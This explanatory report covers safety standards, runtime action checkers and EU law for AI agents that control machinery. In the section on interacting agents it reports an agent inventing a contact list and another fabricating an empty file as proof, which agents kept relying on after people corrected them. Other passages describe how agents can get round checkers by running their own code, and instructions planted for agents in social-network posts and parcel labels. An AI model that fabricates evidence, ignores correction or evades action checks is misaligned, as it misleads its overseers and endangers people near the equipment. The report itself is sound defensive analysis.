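The main functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, is still in its second edition, from 2010. The third is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

The standard treats hardware and software differently. Engineers can measure how often a relay or sensor fails at random, but software faults are systematic, meaning the same conditions trigger them every time. Software developers therefore use more rigorous design and testing techniques as the required level of safety rises. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that this is insufficient for machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a careful development process gives less assurance about its behaviour.

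The draft third edition sorts AI software into three classes. As *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains, developers can build and review class I software with existing techniques, class II only partly, and class III not at all. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft of the standard's first part, applies to class I, and to class II when combined with a separate specification, TS 22440. For class III software, which probably includes large language models, it allows safety levels only for the hardware that runs it.

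The draft also requires engineers analysing hazards to consider malicious and unauthorised actions, which would include someone hijacking an agent. It allows a person to be part of a safety system but doesn't cover human factors in detail, so a plant has to find its own evidence that operators' responses to an alarm fail only 1 time in 10.

An agent can still control equipment if a conventional system provides the protection. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement, as well as AI inside a safety function and AI used to design one. The report describes methods and risks, and TS 22440 will add requirements for the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry by DIN, the German standards body.

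In the hydrogen system, the AI is further from the controls. The model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a confined space and reports this to operators. A guard checks the format, range and integrity of the readings before they reach the model, and a backup function uses no AI. An independent emergency shutdown with a conventional logic solver performs the safety function. A wrong prediction may mislead the operators, but the shutdown doesn't depend on the model.

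IEC registered the final text of the hardware part of IEC 61508 for approval on 29 May 2026. TS 22440 is further behind. The comment period for a committee draft of its third part, which gives application examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* still described the specification as under development. Until TS 22440 is finished, a company that wants to put a class II model inside a safety function has no complete set of requirements for certifying it.

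## Checking agents' actions before they take effect

A plant's emergency shutdown acts on measurements, after something has started to go wrong. Several proposals from 2026 add an earlier check, between an agent's decision and its effect. The agent can only propose an action, which a component outside the agent permits, changes or refuses. SafeGate makes a similar division for a single robot. The newer proposals cover many software agents at once, and their tests involve email, calendars and files rather than machinery.

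Instructions in an agent's prompt can't replace checks on its actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent told never to email customer data may still do so, because nothing blocks the email once the agent decides to send it. Checks inside the agent's own code are stronger, but an agent that can write and run programs may be able to bypass them.

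### One checkpoint for many kinds of action

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a data leak involving three agents. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary office work, but together the steps send payroll information out of the company.

One agent in such a chain may tap buttons on a screen while another calls a program directly. OpenAgentFlow intercepts each action just before it takes effect and records it in a common format, which lists the session, agent, channel, type of action, target, content, the content's source, any further context, and the time. A rule against copying contact details into a calendar then works whether the agent types them on the screen or sends them straight to the calendar program.

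A shared enforcement point takes each record through up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules check whether the agent may use this tool on this target, and flag high-impact actions such as payments and deletions.
2. Further rules check the content and its origin, for example whether an email contains a phone number that some agent read from a protected source.
3. A small language model judges the meaning of actions that the rules haven't settled.
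4. A larger language model decides the cases that remain unclear or that an earlier stage marked for review.

Any stage can refuse an action or rewrite it, for example by removing the phone number from the email.

The second stage needs a record of where data came from, which OpenAgentFlow keeps outside the agents. When an agent looks up a contact, software around the lookup stores the phone number and its source. If a different agent later puts the same number in an email, the enforcement point can match it to the stored record. It ignores the agents' own statements about where a number came from, since these could be mistaken or forged.

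The rules are outside the agents too, so an administrator can add one without changing any agent. In 30 test cases with newly added rules, 27 decisions were correct. The three errors came from how the software matched text, and in one kind of error it mistook a short number for part of a stored phone number.

### Catch rates, false refusals and delay

Chen and colleagues wrote 300 test cases, of which 172 contained an action that the system should refuse. OpenAgentFlow refused 164 of them (95.3%), along with 10 of the 128 harmless actions (7.8%). The fixed rules alone refused 162 of the 172. The ten they missed were disguised leaks, such as private details in an unusual format. The ten harmless actions they refused contained values that resemble private data, such as order numbers and room codes.

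The researchers also tested AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based checker. It refused none of the 172 unsafe actions without a record of previous actions and 94.2% of them with one. This is good evidence that the record helps, but the test cases favoured that result, because 158 of the 172 involved moving data from one application or tool to another. In a second set of 200 cases with a wider range of threats, AgentSpec refused 17% of the unsafe actions without the record and 94.8% with it. It also refused 11 of the 47 harmless actions when it had the record, compared with 3 for OpenAgentFlow.

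More history doesn't help every checker. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, refused 77.9% of the unsafe actions in the first set when given only the text of the current action. When the researchers added the text of earlier steps, its refusal rate fell to 53.5%.

A third test used 1,220 cases from AgentDojo-Traj, a public collection that other researchers assembled. Chen and colleagues compared the staged system with its own final-stage model, Qwen3.8-27B, judging every action alone:

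| Checker | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 5 of 352 | 99 of 868 |
| OpenAgentFlow | 12 of 352 | 17 of 868 |

The staged system is more accurate overall, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but accuracy counts false refusals and missed dangers equally. The stages avoid 82 false refusals but miss 7 more dangers. That trade is worthwhile only if one missed danger does less harm than about 12 false refusals, which is probably true for most calendar entries but not for a command that could flood a plant.

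OpenAgentFlow performed somewhat worse when agents operated an emulated Android phone. Over 98 runs, it blocked 82.5% of the attacks and 3.5% of the harmless actions.

The rule stages take less than half a millisecond for 99% of the actions they decide, but 41% of actions on AgentDojo-Traj reached OpenAgentFlow's large language model. Language models take much longer. A rival checker in the same study, which called GPT-4o for every action, averaged 1.2 seconds. In that time the invented tank gains 12 litres, which hardly matters, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 1.8 metres. A checker that sends actions to a language model could therefore review a decision to open a valve, but not the individual movements of a robot arm.

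### Rules about a sequence of actions

OpenAgentFlow judges one pending action and uses the session's history as evidence. Kaptein and colleagues instead make the whole sequence the thing that a rule describes. Each of their rules takes four inputs: the agent *A*, the steps *P* it has taken so far, the next action *s*\* it proposes, and a shared record Σ of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The rule returns the probability that carrying out the action would break it:

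π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so an agent either may send email or may not. A rule that also uses *P* can let an agent send outside emails until it has read confidential data. Rules that involve several agents can use the shared record Σ. For example, a bank may need to keep its trading agent from seeing facts about a pending deal that its advisory agent has read.

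The checker combines the results of *n* rules into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If 20 rules each give a 5% chance of a violation, the score is 64%, and the checker may block an action it would have allowed under any single rule. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula also treats the rules as independent. If all 20 depend on the same fact, the true chance of a violation could be close to 5%.

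An organisation then sets a limit on the average number of violations and tries to get as much useful work done as possible within it. Like a robotaxi fleet's record of stalls per hour, this average doesn't distinguish scattered violations from a shared fault that makes many tasks go wrong together. Kaptein and colleagues say that weights for particular violations would be easy to add, but a separate limit on simultaneous failures would address this weakness more directly.

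Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its example implementation comes from Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work. The product's scores are severity ratings rather than measured probabilities, and calibrating them would require many recorded sequences in which people have marked the real violations.

### Two permitted commands and a forbidden combination

Suppose the 6,000-litre tank holds 4,800 litres and its inlet is shut. The single-action rules let the maintenance agent operate the outlet and let the production agent open the inlet whenever the level is below 5,400 litres. The maintenance agent could therefore close the outlet, and the production agent could then open the inlet. A further rule, about combined history, prevents this by forbidding agents to open the inlet while the record shows that the outlet is closed.

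| Time | Proposed action | Single-action rules | Rule on the combined history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Maintenance agent closes the outlet | Allowed, because the agent has permission | Allowed, because the inlet is shut |
| 10:10 | Production agent opens the inlet | Allowed, because the agent has permission and the level is 4,800 litres | Refused, because the outlet has been closed since 10:00 |

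With only the single-action rules, the tank overflows at 10:12. A checker that can rewrite actions could open the inlet for 60 seconds instead of refusing, which would add 600 litres and leave the tank at 5,400.

In this example, the checker uses the history in place of a measurement. A position sensor on the outlet would give it the same information and would also detect a technician closing the valve by hand. By contrast, no instrument can measure where a phone number came from. A checker for machinery should therefore measure what it can and use the history for the rest, such as which agent has reserved the outlet and until when.

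### How rarely built-in guardrails intervened

In *From Craft to Kernel*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often the safeguards built into two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, stop unsafe actions. OpenClaw's safeguards stopped 118 of 1,914 unsafe actions (6.2%), and NanoBot's stopped 1.4%. The researchers added their own checker, Arbiter-K, which runs outside the language model. It marks data from untrusted sources and keeps that data away from risky operations until a fixed check or a person clears it. With Arbiter-K, OpenClaw stopped 93.0% of the unsafe actions and NanoBot stopped 94.2%.

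The test conditions probably make the built-in safeguards look worse than they are in ordinary use. Wen and colleagues took their cases from attacks that had already succeeded, replayed each one up to the dangerous step, and recorded whether the system blocked that step. If a system's defences stop 900 of 1,000 attacks, a test that uses only the other 100 will give them a score near zero. The 6.2% is therefore a share of successful attacks rather than of all attacks. The attacks also came from runs with older models, GPT-4o and versions of Claude from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4. Even so, the result shows that when an attack gets past the model, the safeguards around these two systems seldom stop it.

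Arbiter-K also refused some harmless work. OpenClaw allowed 290 of 312 harmless actions on its own and 277 with Arbiter-K. The extra refusals mostly affected messages to outsiders, calendar changes, and tasks handed from one session to another. Reading and browsing almost always went ahead. In a plant, nearly every useful command changes something, so false refusals could be more common there.

One of Wen and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the case for sequence rules. Rules that check each action individually stopped 93.0% of the unsafe actions on their own, and the full set of rules did no better. But in Chen and colleagues' first test, AgentSpec stopped nothing until it had the history. The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. A dangerous step such as deleting files can be recognisable on its own, whereas the leaks in Chen and colleagues' test consisted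 of steps that each looked normal. Arbiter-K's individual rules may also use labels that the system derived from earlier steps. Neither test shows which kind of danger is more common in a plant.

### What an action check still misses

An action check is only as reliable as its information about the equipment. Suppose the 6,000-litre tank is filling at 10 litres a second with its outlet closed, and the checker's level reading of 4,800 litres is 90 seconds old. The tank now contains 5,700 litres, so if the checker lets the production agent add another 600, 300 will spill. The checker should reject readings that are too old, and the acceptable age depends on how fast the level can change.

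The shared record can also lag behind the agents' actions. In Kyvvu's product, an update takes time to reach every check. If the maintenance agent proposes closing the outlet and the production agent proposes opening the inlet at almost the same moment, the checker may approve both before either appears in the record. A reservation system like the one for warehouse aisles would prevent this, because an agent would have to reserve the whole tank before operating either valve. However, agents would sometimes have to wait for each other.

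The rules omit some physical effects. A rule about water levels would allow an agent to close the outlet valve too quickly, which in a long pipe can cause a pressure surge and burst the pipe. The checker records such a command as a success. Someone has to identify the hazard first, through a method such as STPA, and then write a rule about how fast the valve may close.

A checker also covers only the actions that pass through it. If an agent can run its own code and the network lets that code reach the valve's controller, the agent can bypass the checker. Engineers can prevent this by having the controller accept commands only from the checker, but that doesn't cover a technician who turns the valve by hand.

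Finally, the checker itself can fail. Kaptein and colleagues call it a single point of failure and recommend blocking every action when it is unavailable. That is sensible for an agent that sends email, but if the checker fails while the tank's inlet is open and its outlet is closed, the command to shut the inlet is blocked too, so the tank can overflow. Exempting that command doesn't fully solve the problem, because shutting the inlet while the outlet is open runs the tank dry. The level switches at the top and bottom of the tank cover both cases, as long as they don't depend on the checker.

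A checker that keeps running can still make the wrong decisions. It is a large program, and Arbiter-K's prototype has almost 29,000 lines of code. A faulty new central rule also applies to every agent at once. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that only logs what it would have done. A plant could then see how many harmless commands the rule would have refused, though a short trial can miss rare dangers here too.

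### How interacting agents fail

An agent can pass every check on its own actions and still mislead another agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of this kind and matches them to controls. Staff at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department. Publication doesn't commit the government to any policy.

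A 2025 study by four of the new report's five authors argued that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, so organisations have to test the whole system. The new report recommends starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and adding more only as the results justify it. For the risks of individual agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including a framework that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026.

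These are some of the failures that can occur even when one organisation controls every agent:

| Failure | What happens | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Miscommunication | One agent leaves out a detail and the next one guesses it | Forms with required fields, and instructions to ask when a field is empty |
| Cascading error | An agent accepts another agent's wrong output as correct | Plausibility checks at each handoff, and a check of the final result against the original task |
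| False consensus | Several agents agree on the same wrong answer | Different models, and votes in which no agent receives the others' answers first |
| Drift | An invented fact enters a shared record and agents rely on it | Labels that record where each entry came from, and regular checks against an outside source |
| Confused deputy | An agent without permission gets one with permission to act for it | A fresh check of authority before every privileged action |
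| Orphaned agents | Someone stops a supervising agent, but the agents it started keep running | Shutdown commands that reach every subordinate agent, and time limits |
| Overloaded reviewers | Agents propose actions faster than people can assess them | Limits on each reviewer's workload, and pauses for low-priority agents |

Reid and colleagues cite fairly direct evidence of false consensus. In a study of more than 350 language models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two people who worked separately.

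Drift occurred in an experiment called AI Village while several agents from different companies were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents treated as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

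A similar mistake could defeat the tank's history rule. If an agent can write "outlet reopened at 10:05" in the shared record, the checker will let the production agent open the inlet at 10:10, even if the outlet is still closed. OpenAgentFlow's principle of trusting only what its own software has observed would prevent this, if the software receives the outlet valve's position.

A confused deputy is harder for an action check to detect. Suppose the maintenance agent isn't allowed to operate the inlet, so it asks the production agent to open it. The command then comes from an agent with the right permission. To refuse it, the checker has to trace the request back to the maintenance agent, and for that it needs a record of the agents' messages as well as their actions.

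Some of these failures are still mostly a future concern. Reid and colleagues consulted companies for their report and had not yet seen any that deliberately connected agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Companies also rarely publish the failures they catch internally, so nobody knows how common each type is.

### What no single organisation controls

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents and can apply every control in the table. In the second, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation has less control in each successive tier because more of the agents that can affect it belong to others.

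Even agreeing on what a form means is harder between organisations than within one. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. The order passes a format check because every required field is filled in and correctly formatted. The two companies have to agree in advance on date formats and units, including the units for pressures and flow rates.

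Shared resources such as reservoirs and power lines create a more serious problem. Suppose ten companies' agents draw power from a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and each company's checker allows its agent up to 15. The agents normally draw 8 megawatts each, or 80 in total. When the price drops, they all raise their demand to 12, and the total reaches 120. Each checker approves the increase because it is within its own agent's limit, and none of them has data on the total demand.

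The line's operator can limit total demand with quotas, prices, or automatic cut-offs that act when demand gets too high. Reid and colleagues think that restraint by individual companies won't be enough, because a company that holds back leaves more for its competitors. They point to simulations in which language-model agents shared a fishery or a pasture and usually depleted it, though a sustainable strategy was available. Those agents had neutral instructions and no quotas, so the result doesn't show how agents behave under enforced limits.

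The report also suggests requiring a delay between an agent's decision and its effect in a market, so that many agents reacting to the same signal don't set off a spiral. Physical systems need exceptions because, for example, a 30-second delay on a command to shut the tank's inlet would let in another 300 litres.

Accidents involving several organisations are harder to investigate because each organisation's logs cover only its own systems. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants share a system for identifying agents and digitally sign their records. A signature shows that a company vouches for an entry and makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prove that the recorded action took place. Reversing an action may require another company's cooperation, which takes far longer than the action did.

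On the open internet, an organisation can't rely on agreements with the parties its agents deal with. A study that Reid and colleagues cite found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for AI agents in posts on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. An organisation can't prevent those posts, but it can limit its own agents to approved services and make sure they never treat outside text as a command.

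Kaptein and colleagues leave open the problem of agents from other organisations, because extending a shared record across companies raises questions of trust and liability. A plant's checker can refuse commands from a water supplier's agent, but it can't stop that agent from raising the pressure in the supplier's own pipe. Buncefield's control room had a similar problem with its incoming pipelines. To protect the invented tank, the plant would need its own shut-off valve where the supplier's pipe enters the site, controlled by its own level switch.

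## European law on machines controlled by AI

An accident with one warehouse robot can involve four companies. Suppose a warehouse in the European Union has 200 mobile robots. One company made them, and a second provides the language model that sends each robot to a shelf. An integrator connected the model to the robots and installed the system, and a retailer operates it. The robot maker and the model provider both send updates over the internet.

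The main law for this invented fleet is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027 (Article 54). It sets safety requirements for machines that companies sell or put into service in the EU, but excludes road vehicles and aircraft (Article 2). Other relevant laws are the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk; the Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation; and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products.

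### Requirements for the robots

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires each robot to work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, and some robots need both (section 3.3.3). The robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a person sends commands remotely (section 3.3). A robot must stop for someone kneeling in an aisle even if the model sent it down that aisle.

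The manufacturer sets the limits of those safety functions in a risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change a setting in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning (section 1.2.1). The language model therefore must not be able to raise the robots' speed beyond what their brakes and sensors allow. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time.

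Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function, which sends information and alerts to a person at a distance (section 3.2.4). The supervisor may use it only to stop or start a robot or move it to a safe position, and only with a view of the robot and its working area. The language model can't be the supervisor, because the regulation defines a supervisor as a person. But the regulation doesn't limit how many robots one person may supervise. If each of the 200 robots sends one alert in an eight-hour shift, a single supervisor receives 25 an hour. If a bad update multiplies the alerts by ten, one arrives about every 14 seconds.

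The robots also must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive, so a lost connection could stop all 200 at once. Losing or regaining a connection must not create a hazard, and the robots must not start unexpectedly (section 1.2.6). This rule addresses accidents like the one at the Christmas Creek mine, where a truck reportedly reversed into another after its connection came back.

### When an outside body must assess the AI

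Manufacturers assess most machines themselves (Article 25). For the categories in Part A of Annex I, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Part A includes self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If such a system is built into a robot, the outside assessment covers only that system.

The fleet's design therefore determines whether it needs a notified body. If a learned model decides whether the robot must brake for a person, it performs a safety function. If a laser scanner with fixed logic makes that decision and the language model only chooses routes, Part A doesn't apply to the language model. The scanner falls under Part B, so its maker can avoid a notified body by following EU-recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

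This gives robot makers a reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. A law-firm article on Mondaq recommends the same separation, with speed limits, protective stops and monitored zones that the AI can't override. But then no outside body has to examine the language model that directs all 200 robots.

The regulation's definitions, in Article 3, don't include "self-evolving". A model that learns from each day's work clearly qualifies, but many language models change only when the provider releases a new version. A manufacturer could argue that such a model isn't self-evolving and needs no assessment by a notified body, even if it controls when the robots brake. The other requirements of Annex III would still apply, but only the manufacturer would have checked compliance.

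### When the AI Act treats the model as a safety component

The AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a third-party assessment for health and safety reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026.

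A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation doesn't qualify, but this exception doesn't cover a system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The result for the invented fleet depends on what else protects people:

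| What the language model does | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|
| Chooses routes, while separate scanners stop the robots for people | Probably not |
| Decides whether a robot must brake for a person | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Chooses routes and is the only safeguard keeping robots out of aisles where people work | Probably, because its failure would endanger people |

A provider might market the third system as route optimisation. Recital 7 of the Omnibus, part of the explanatory text before the articles, ties a system's safety function to the purpose its provider gives it. But the definition also includes the failure test, which doesn't depend on the provider's description. The system may still fall outside the rule because of the second condition. If the system isn't "self-evolving", it may not need a third-party assessment, and then it isn't high-risk under this rule, however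 dangerous its failure would be.

### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

Most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to machinery, even when it is classified as high-risk, because the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, including the classification rule and an article on tests in real-world conditions. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French workplace-risk body EUROGIP, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describe the effect similarly.

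The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers that a law gives it. The new requirements must reflect those in the AI Act on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents.

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's product-related duties to 2 August 2028 and set the same deadline for the delegated acts on machinery. Mondaq's start date of August 2027 for the duties on AI in products such as machinery is therefore out of date.

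| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| September 2026 | The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties begin |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for countries to put the Product Liability Directive into national law |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as safety components in water and electricity supply |
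| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for AI in products, and the delegated acts on machinery must apply |

An agent that keeps a water utility's tank from overflowing could therefore be subject to the AI Act's own duties eight months before the equivalent machinery requirements apply to the warehouse fleet.

The Machinery Regulation may apply for a little over 18 months without the new AI requirements, though the Commission could adopt them sooner. If it missed the deadline, no direct AI Act duties would apply to machinery makers instead, but they would still have to meet the existing requirements. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm that analysed the change before its adoption, says manufacturers must carry out risk assessments even before harmonised standards exist. It advises them to use current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to consider the state of science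 and technology.

Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can also rely on standards written for the AI Act. A system that follows them would be legally presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

### Who answers for a harmful update

In most cases, the robot maker answers first. Suppose the robots react and brake like the ones in the earlier collision example, which need 2 metres to stop from 2 metres a second. Their scanners order a stop when a person is 2.5 metres away, which leaves half a metre to spare. If an update raises the speed to 3 metres a second, the robot covers 1.5 metres before its brakes act and has 1 metre left. The brakes slow it by 2 metres per second squared, so it hits the person at

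√(3² − 2 × 2 × 1) = 2.2 metres a second.

If the robot maker released the update, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robots, and tell the authorities about the risk (Article 10 of the Machinery Regulation).

The robot maker may also be responsible if the model provider released the update and the new model started requesting a speed of 3 metres a second. A robot's connection to a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation (Annex III, section 1.1.9), so the robot should have refused the request. The regulation treats software as a safety component only if a company sells it separately and intends it for a safety function, so a provider's general-purpose language model will usually fall outside this definition.

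Article 25 of the AI Act requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk AI system to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. It doesn't cover the fleet, because it isn't among the articles that apply directly to machinery or those that the delegated acts must reflect. The robot maker therefore has to negotiate its own contract for advance notice of model updates.

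An integrator has a manufacturer's duties if it combines the robots and the model into one system and markets that system under its own name. An integrator that only distributes the robots takes on the same duties if it modifies them in a way that might affect their compliance (Article 17).

The test is harder for the retailer to meet. It becomes the manufacturer only if it makes a "substantial modification", a change that the original manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk (Articles 3 and 18). The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. If the retailer raised the speed to 3 metres a second, the robots would need 3.75 metres to stop. The change would probably qualify if the robots then needed longer-range scanners connected to their safety controls.

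Other dangerous changes don't meet this definition. If the retailer sets idle robots to wait in front of a fire exit, the risk increases, but the robots need no new scanner or stronger frame, so the retailer doesn't become the manufacturer. Workplace-safety law may still make it responsible.

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation. According to Mondaq, it treats software and AI as products and holds manufacturers liable for defects that come from updates or from missing security updates. The model provider could therefore face a claim as the manufacturer of a defective product, even though the Machinery Regulation barely applies to it. An injured worker may be unable to show whether the robot, the model or the link between them failed. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive lets courts presume that the product was defective and that the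 defect caused the harm.

These presumptions matter because the worker may not get the robots' records. The Machinery Regulation requires that a log of safety-software versions be kept for five years after each upload and, for self-evolving systems, that data on safety-related decisions be kept for one year. Both are kept only to show the authorities, on request, that the machine conforms. If a claim begins 18 months after an accident, the decision data may already have been deleted.

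The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. This duty would apply if an intruder raised the robots' speed through the update channel, but probably not if an engineer typed the wrong speed. The robot maker would still have to correct the engineer's mistake and report the risk under the Machinery Regulation.

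### Harm between machines that each conform

Suppose the retailer adds 50 pallet-carrying robots from another manufacturer, with their own control system. Each kind of robot can pass its own assessment by stopping in time for a parked trolley, but the two kinds can still collide head-on, like the two identical robots in the earlier example.

How far the Machinery Regulation covers this depends mainly on whether the machines form an assembly. Article 3 treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to function as an integral whole for the same end. The original 200 robots probably meet this definition because they share a task and a dispatcher. The pallet robots probably aren't part of that assembly while their control system is separate. If the integrator later lets the language model direct both fleets to load the same lorries, the integrator may have created a new assembly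 and become its manufacturer, even without changing any hardware.

The provisions differ in what they expressly reach:

| Provision | Requirement | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, Part B, point 1 | Assess the risks of interactions between machines | The installed assembly |
| Annex III, section 1.2.1 | Apply safety controls coherently | The installed assembly |
| Annex III, section 1.2.4.4 | Make stop controls also stop related equipment that could be dangerous | Machines designed to work together |
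| Annex III, section 3.3.3 | Use an enclosed zone, obstacle detection or both | Each autonomous mobile machine |
| Annex III, section 3.5.1 | Prevent collisions with people and other machines on the way to a charger | Each mobile machine that charges automatically |
| Annex III, section 4.1.2.6 | Make it possible to fit anti-collision systems | Fixed or rail-mounted lifting machines that can move in the same place |
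| Article 10 | Correct, withdraw or recall faulty machines | The affected machines that a manufacturer has supplied |

An assembly is itself machinery, so the requirements for a single machine apply to it too.

The rules still partly cover two fleets that don't form an assembly. Each manufacturer must consider the risks of the area where its robots will move, and the robots' sensors must detect obstacles that threaten safe operation. Other robots are a foreseeable obstacle in a warehouse, so a manufacturer that tested only with stationary obstacles would have a weak defence. But neither manufacturer has an express duty to assess the two fleets together, and each may lack the braking distances of the other's robots. The retailer can more easily get both sets of figures, and as an employer it has duties under workplace-safety law.

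The assembly rule helps less with a fault that affects many sites. If 40 retailers each have a warehouse with 200 of these robots, one faulty update can stop all 8,000 on the same day. Each warehouse is at most one assembly, so the duty to assess interactions doesn't extend beyond that warehouse. Annex III doesn't limit how many machines one update may disable or require manufacturers to release updates in stages. Article 10 requires the manufacturer to correct the fault, but only once it has reason to believe the robots don't conform.

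### Whether the AI Act suits agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Its accuracy requirement is written for outputs that are either correct or incorrect, but an open-ended task may have no single right answer. Its list of attacks includes corrupted training data but not hidden instructions in material an agent reads. Its requirement for a stop button is written as if stopping were simple, but an agent may already have done something irreversible or may have no clear safe state to return to.

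Interactions between agents can also cause harm when no single model's output is harmful. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this risk but doesn't explain how to reduce it or whether model providers are responsible for it.

The contrary view is that product-safety law already covers physical hazards, whatever technology causes them. Recital 42 of the Omnibus supports this approach on narrower grounds, citing possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of machinery. It also requires protection consistent with the AI Act's.

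Under Annex III, an error in a control system's logic must not lead to a hazard, whether a programmer wrote the logic or a model learned it. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. That wording is broad enough to cover an instruction hidden in a parcel label and read by a robot's camera.

The contrary view is mostly right about single robots in the warehouse fleet. It's easy to tell whether a robot hit someone, even though it may be hard to tell which route is best. Stopping also usually leaves a warehouse robot in a safe state, which isn't true of every agent that runs an industrial process. But a broad requirement doesn't specify how a manufacturer can prove that a language model meets it. Manufacturers can largely avoid this problem by using conventional controls for the safety functions.

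Gardhouse and Oueslati's point about interactions is harder to answer, because machinery law covers interactions within an assembly but not expressly those between separate fleets or across many sites. The delegated acts due by August 2028 could widen or narrow this gap. Gardhouse and Oueslati say that the AI Act's drafters didn't have agents in mind, so if the Commission copies the Act's requirements closely, it will carry their weaknesses into machinery law. But the Omnibus seems to let the Commission add other requirements, such as a duty to test what happens when an update fails on every robot at once.
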